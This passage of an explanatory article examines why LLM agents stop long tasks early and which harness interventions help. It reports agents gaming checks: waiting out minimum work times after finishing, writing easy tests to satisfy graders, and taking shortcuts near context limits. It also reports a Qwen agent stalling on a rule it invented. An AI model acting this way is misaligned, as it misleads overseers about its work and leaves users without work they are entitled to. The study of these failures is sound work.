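| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 5.0 times |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 12.1 times |

When asked to work for the longest period, Fable 5.1 stopped early 89% of the time, typically after less than a third of the period. When asked to work for the shortest, it overran 79% of the time, typically by 80%. The overruns make an aversion to work an unlikely explanation for the early stops. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko conclude that Fable mostly works for as long as the task needs, regardless of the time requested. It responded much more strongly to the requested time on open-ended tasks, where there is always something left to improve.

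The difference comes mainly from the model. When the researchers ran Fable in OpenAI's harness and Astra in Anthropic's on some of the tasks, Astra still followed the requested times far more closely than Fable.

Stopping early was often reasonable, because extra time seldom improved the work. On nearly two thirds of tasks, each agent got the same score when asked to work for the longest time as for the shortest, and on about a quarter it scored higher. But on one computer-use task, Fable scored 36% when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100% when asked to work for an hour.

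### Reminders to continue

Coding agents can also receive reminders about their token budget. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench and the Completion Cliff*, a blog post about OpenAI's Codex, describes a setting that counts the tokens used and adds a note to the agent's context at regular intervals, such as after every million tokens of an eight-million budget. The post recommends these reminders for agents that run out of time, but doesn't test them. They could help or hurt an agent like Sonnet 4.5. An early note that most of the budget remains might correct a false belief that little is left, while a later note that little remains might prompt the agent to wrap up.

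There is some evidence on reminders about the work itself. In *OptionWorld*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested six systems as personal assistants in 60-day simulations. Each simulation contains 24 problems that the assistant has to notice and solve before a deadline, such as an insurer listing a premium as unpaid when the bank has a receipt. The systems solved between 24% and 62% of the problems.

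Forgetting explains only some of the failures. In about half of them, the agent had obtained all the main facts before the deadline. In the cases where Zhang and colleagues could check exactly what the agent had in view, 35.5% of failures happened even though the facts were still in view at the agent's last chance to act.

To test whether reminders would help, researchers restored the saved state from two cases in which an agent had stalled and let the agent continue three times under each condition. A general reminder to review unfinished work never led to a suitable action. A more specific reminder, which mentioned following up, retrying after a restriction had ended and trying another permitted approach, led to a suitable action in one of three runs in each case.

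In one case, that action solved the problem. In the other, the agent had to resolve a conflict between an inspection and a pickup by day 22. After the specific reminder, it asked for clarification on day 22 and carried out the agreed solution on day 27, five days late. The reminder got the agent working again, but too late to finish the remaining steps on time.

These numbers are tiny. If both reminders were equally effective, there would still be a 23% chance of both successful restarts coming from the specific one. But the case shows how an action reminder can fail even when the agent responds to it. A reminder should come early enough to leave time for replies, approval and the final action, not just the next step.

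Agents also stalled because they lacked facts or followed false rules. Zhang and colleagues supplied missing facts at three saved states, and at two of these, success rose from zero to three out of three runs. In another case, a Qwen model's request failed because the evidence didn't match the required procedure. The model guessed that it needed another record, which nobody had asked for. It saved a note to retry once the record arrived, and was still waiting days later.

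The agent was following a rule it had invented, so greater patience would not have helped, even though it seemed to be putting off a small task day after day, like Akerlof with his unsent package. To test the effect of false rules, Zhang and colleagues planted a note that wrongly forbade Qwen3-Max from contacting someone. The model made the permitted inquiry in five of 60 trials with the original note, eight when the note was reworded without changing its meaning, and all 60 when the note was corrected. The test covered only the inquiry, so it doesn't show how many tasks the model would then have finished.

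### How the interventions bear on present bias

Few of these trials were designed to test present bias, but the present-bias model still gives a prediction for each intervention. The table compares these predictions with those of rival explanations.

| Intervention | Prediction if present bias is the cause | Prediction of rival explanations | What researchers and developers observed |
|---|---|---|---|
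| Verified checkpoint | Helps strongly biased agents if failing it has consequences, but feedback alone changes little | Helps agents whatever their β, by exposing errors and missing work | Sprints with checks seemed to help Opus 4.5, but Opus 4.6 worked well without sprints |
| Interim reward in training | Helps agents with a low β and can hurt those with a β near 1 | Helps most agents by showing which steps were useful, but may teach some to stop at partial credit | Nobody has compared agents with different β; Ma and colleagues got more tasks completed by removing discounting |
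| Visible deadline | Changes little if the agent already knows the time | Helps agents that don't track time or act on it | A countdown raised deals from 4% to 32% for one model, but gains varied widely |
| Budget reminder | Changes little if the agent already knows its budget | Helps agents that think the budget is nearly gone | A larger apparent window stopped Sonnet 4.5's shortcuts, but there is no direct test of reminders |
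| Refusing an unverified finish | The agent stalls or does as little as it can | An agent that overestimated its work continues once it learns what is missing | In one study, the rule removed all six early stops but added only one supported completion |
| Context reset | Changes little, because the work and the reward stay the same | Helps if the cause is a full window or a false belief about the limit | Essential for Sonnet 4.5 and unnecessary for Opus 4.5 |

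The clearest results come from changing what agents knew or believed. Cognition changed the apparent limit, Sehgal and colleagues displayed the time, and Zhang and colleagues corrected a false rule. In each case, the agents' behaviour changed although the work and the reward stayed the same. Present bias could still contribute to some stops, but it isn't needed to explain why any of these interventions worked.

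The effect of a checkpoint is especially hard to interpret because a checkpoint does several things at once. Suppose the harness in the booking task stops the agent after every ten files, runs the tests and lists the files that still use the old library. The tests would catch a shared function that the agent had broken. The list would replace information lost in compaction and expose a false report that the job was done. Even a perfectly patient agent would benefit from this help, so a higher completion rate would not show that the original agent was impatient.

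A researcher could isolate present bias by giving two groups of LLM agents the same tests and lists of remaining work at each checkpoint, but making only one group forfeit the final reward if it falls behind. Feedback alone would not change the behavior of a present-biased agent that already knew what remained, but the threat of losing the reward could keep it working, as interim deadlines do in the four-step task. If both groups improved equally, the information would be the more likely reason. The design works only if the agents value the reward.

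### Rushing, waiting and gaming the check

An agent that believes time is short may do worse work in order to finish. Sonnet 4.5's shortcuts near the context limit are the best example. Visible deadlines don't always have this effect. When GPT-5.1-chat-latest negotiated, the average value of the final deals was almost the same with and without the countdown.

Telling an agent to track time can itself make it perform worse. When Sehgal and colleagues removed the simulated speaking time, GPT-5-mini reached a deal in 98% of four-minute negotiations. When they told the model to keep track of time on its own, the rate fell to 21%.

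A minimum working time has the opposite risk, because an agent can satisfy it without doing anything useful. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko examined 49 of GPT-6 Astra's punctual runs on tasks with tools. Near the end, the agent was still doing productive work in 11 runs and rechecking earlier work, which may have had some value, in 24. In the other 14, it appeared to have finished and then ran a command to wait until the time was up. On a multiple-choice question, Fable 5.1 had its answer after about 20 of the requested 75 seconds, then kept checking the clock until time ran out.

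Forcing agents to continue can also waste money on hopeless tasks. Lin and colleagues found that stopping runs when the agent judged success impossible saved 28% to 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs, while lowering the success rate by only 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. A harness that rejects unfinished results should therefore still let the agent report that it can't complete the task.

A checkpoint is useful only if it tests the work well. An agent trained to satisfy a grader may write a few easy tests and stop once they pass, as in Fu's examples. A sprint contract carries a similar risk because the generator proposes how to test its own work. Anthropic reduced this risk by having a separate evaluator review the proposal, but the evaluator was also too lenient at first. It found real faults, dismissed them as minor and approved the work. Anthropic had to read the evaluator's logs and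 revise its instructions several times, and the evaluator still missed bugs in less visible features.

Checks can steer the work in unintended ways too. In Anthropic's experiments with website design, the criterion that the best designs are "museum quality" made the results look more alike. Anthropic also kept the planner from specifying technical details, because a mistake in them would spread to everything built on them.

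### Choosing a remedy for each kind of stop

The right remedy depends on why the run ended, so a developer should read some logs before choosing one. The suggestions below draw on the results of these trials and the distinctions between types of stopping. Several have not been tested on current models.

| What the log shows | What to try |
|---|---|
| The run ended because a message had no tool call | Require an explicit signal to finish |
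| The agent declared success after losing the list of remaining work | Keep the list in a file and have the agent read it before finishing |
| The agent declared success with the unfinished work in view | Have a separate evaluator check the result and list specific faults |
| The agent wrapped up because it thought its context or budget was running out | Show the true amount left, and use a context reset if that fails |
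| The agent stalled or waited without a valid reason | Supply missing facts, correct false rules in its notes and name a permitted next action |
| The agent said it could not continue | Check whether the task is feasible, then offer a route or let it stop |
| The agent made an error it could not undo | Save copies before risky actions and run tests more often |
| The agent had planned to finish, knew what remained, learned nothing new and quit | Measure β, then try interim deadlines or split rewards |

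A countdown is easy to add to tasks with real deadlines, but its effect varies so much between models that developers should compare it with simply stating the time limit. Interim deadlines should leave time for every later step, as the scheduling case shows.

Developers also need to repeat these tests when they change models. Anthropic first tried to simplify its harness by removing many parts at once, but performance fell and it couldn't tell which parts had mattered. It could tell more clearly when it removed one part at a time.
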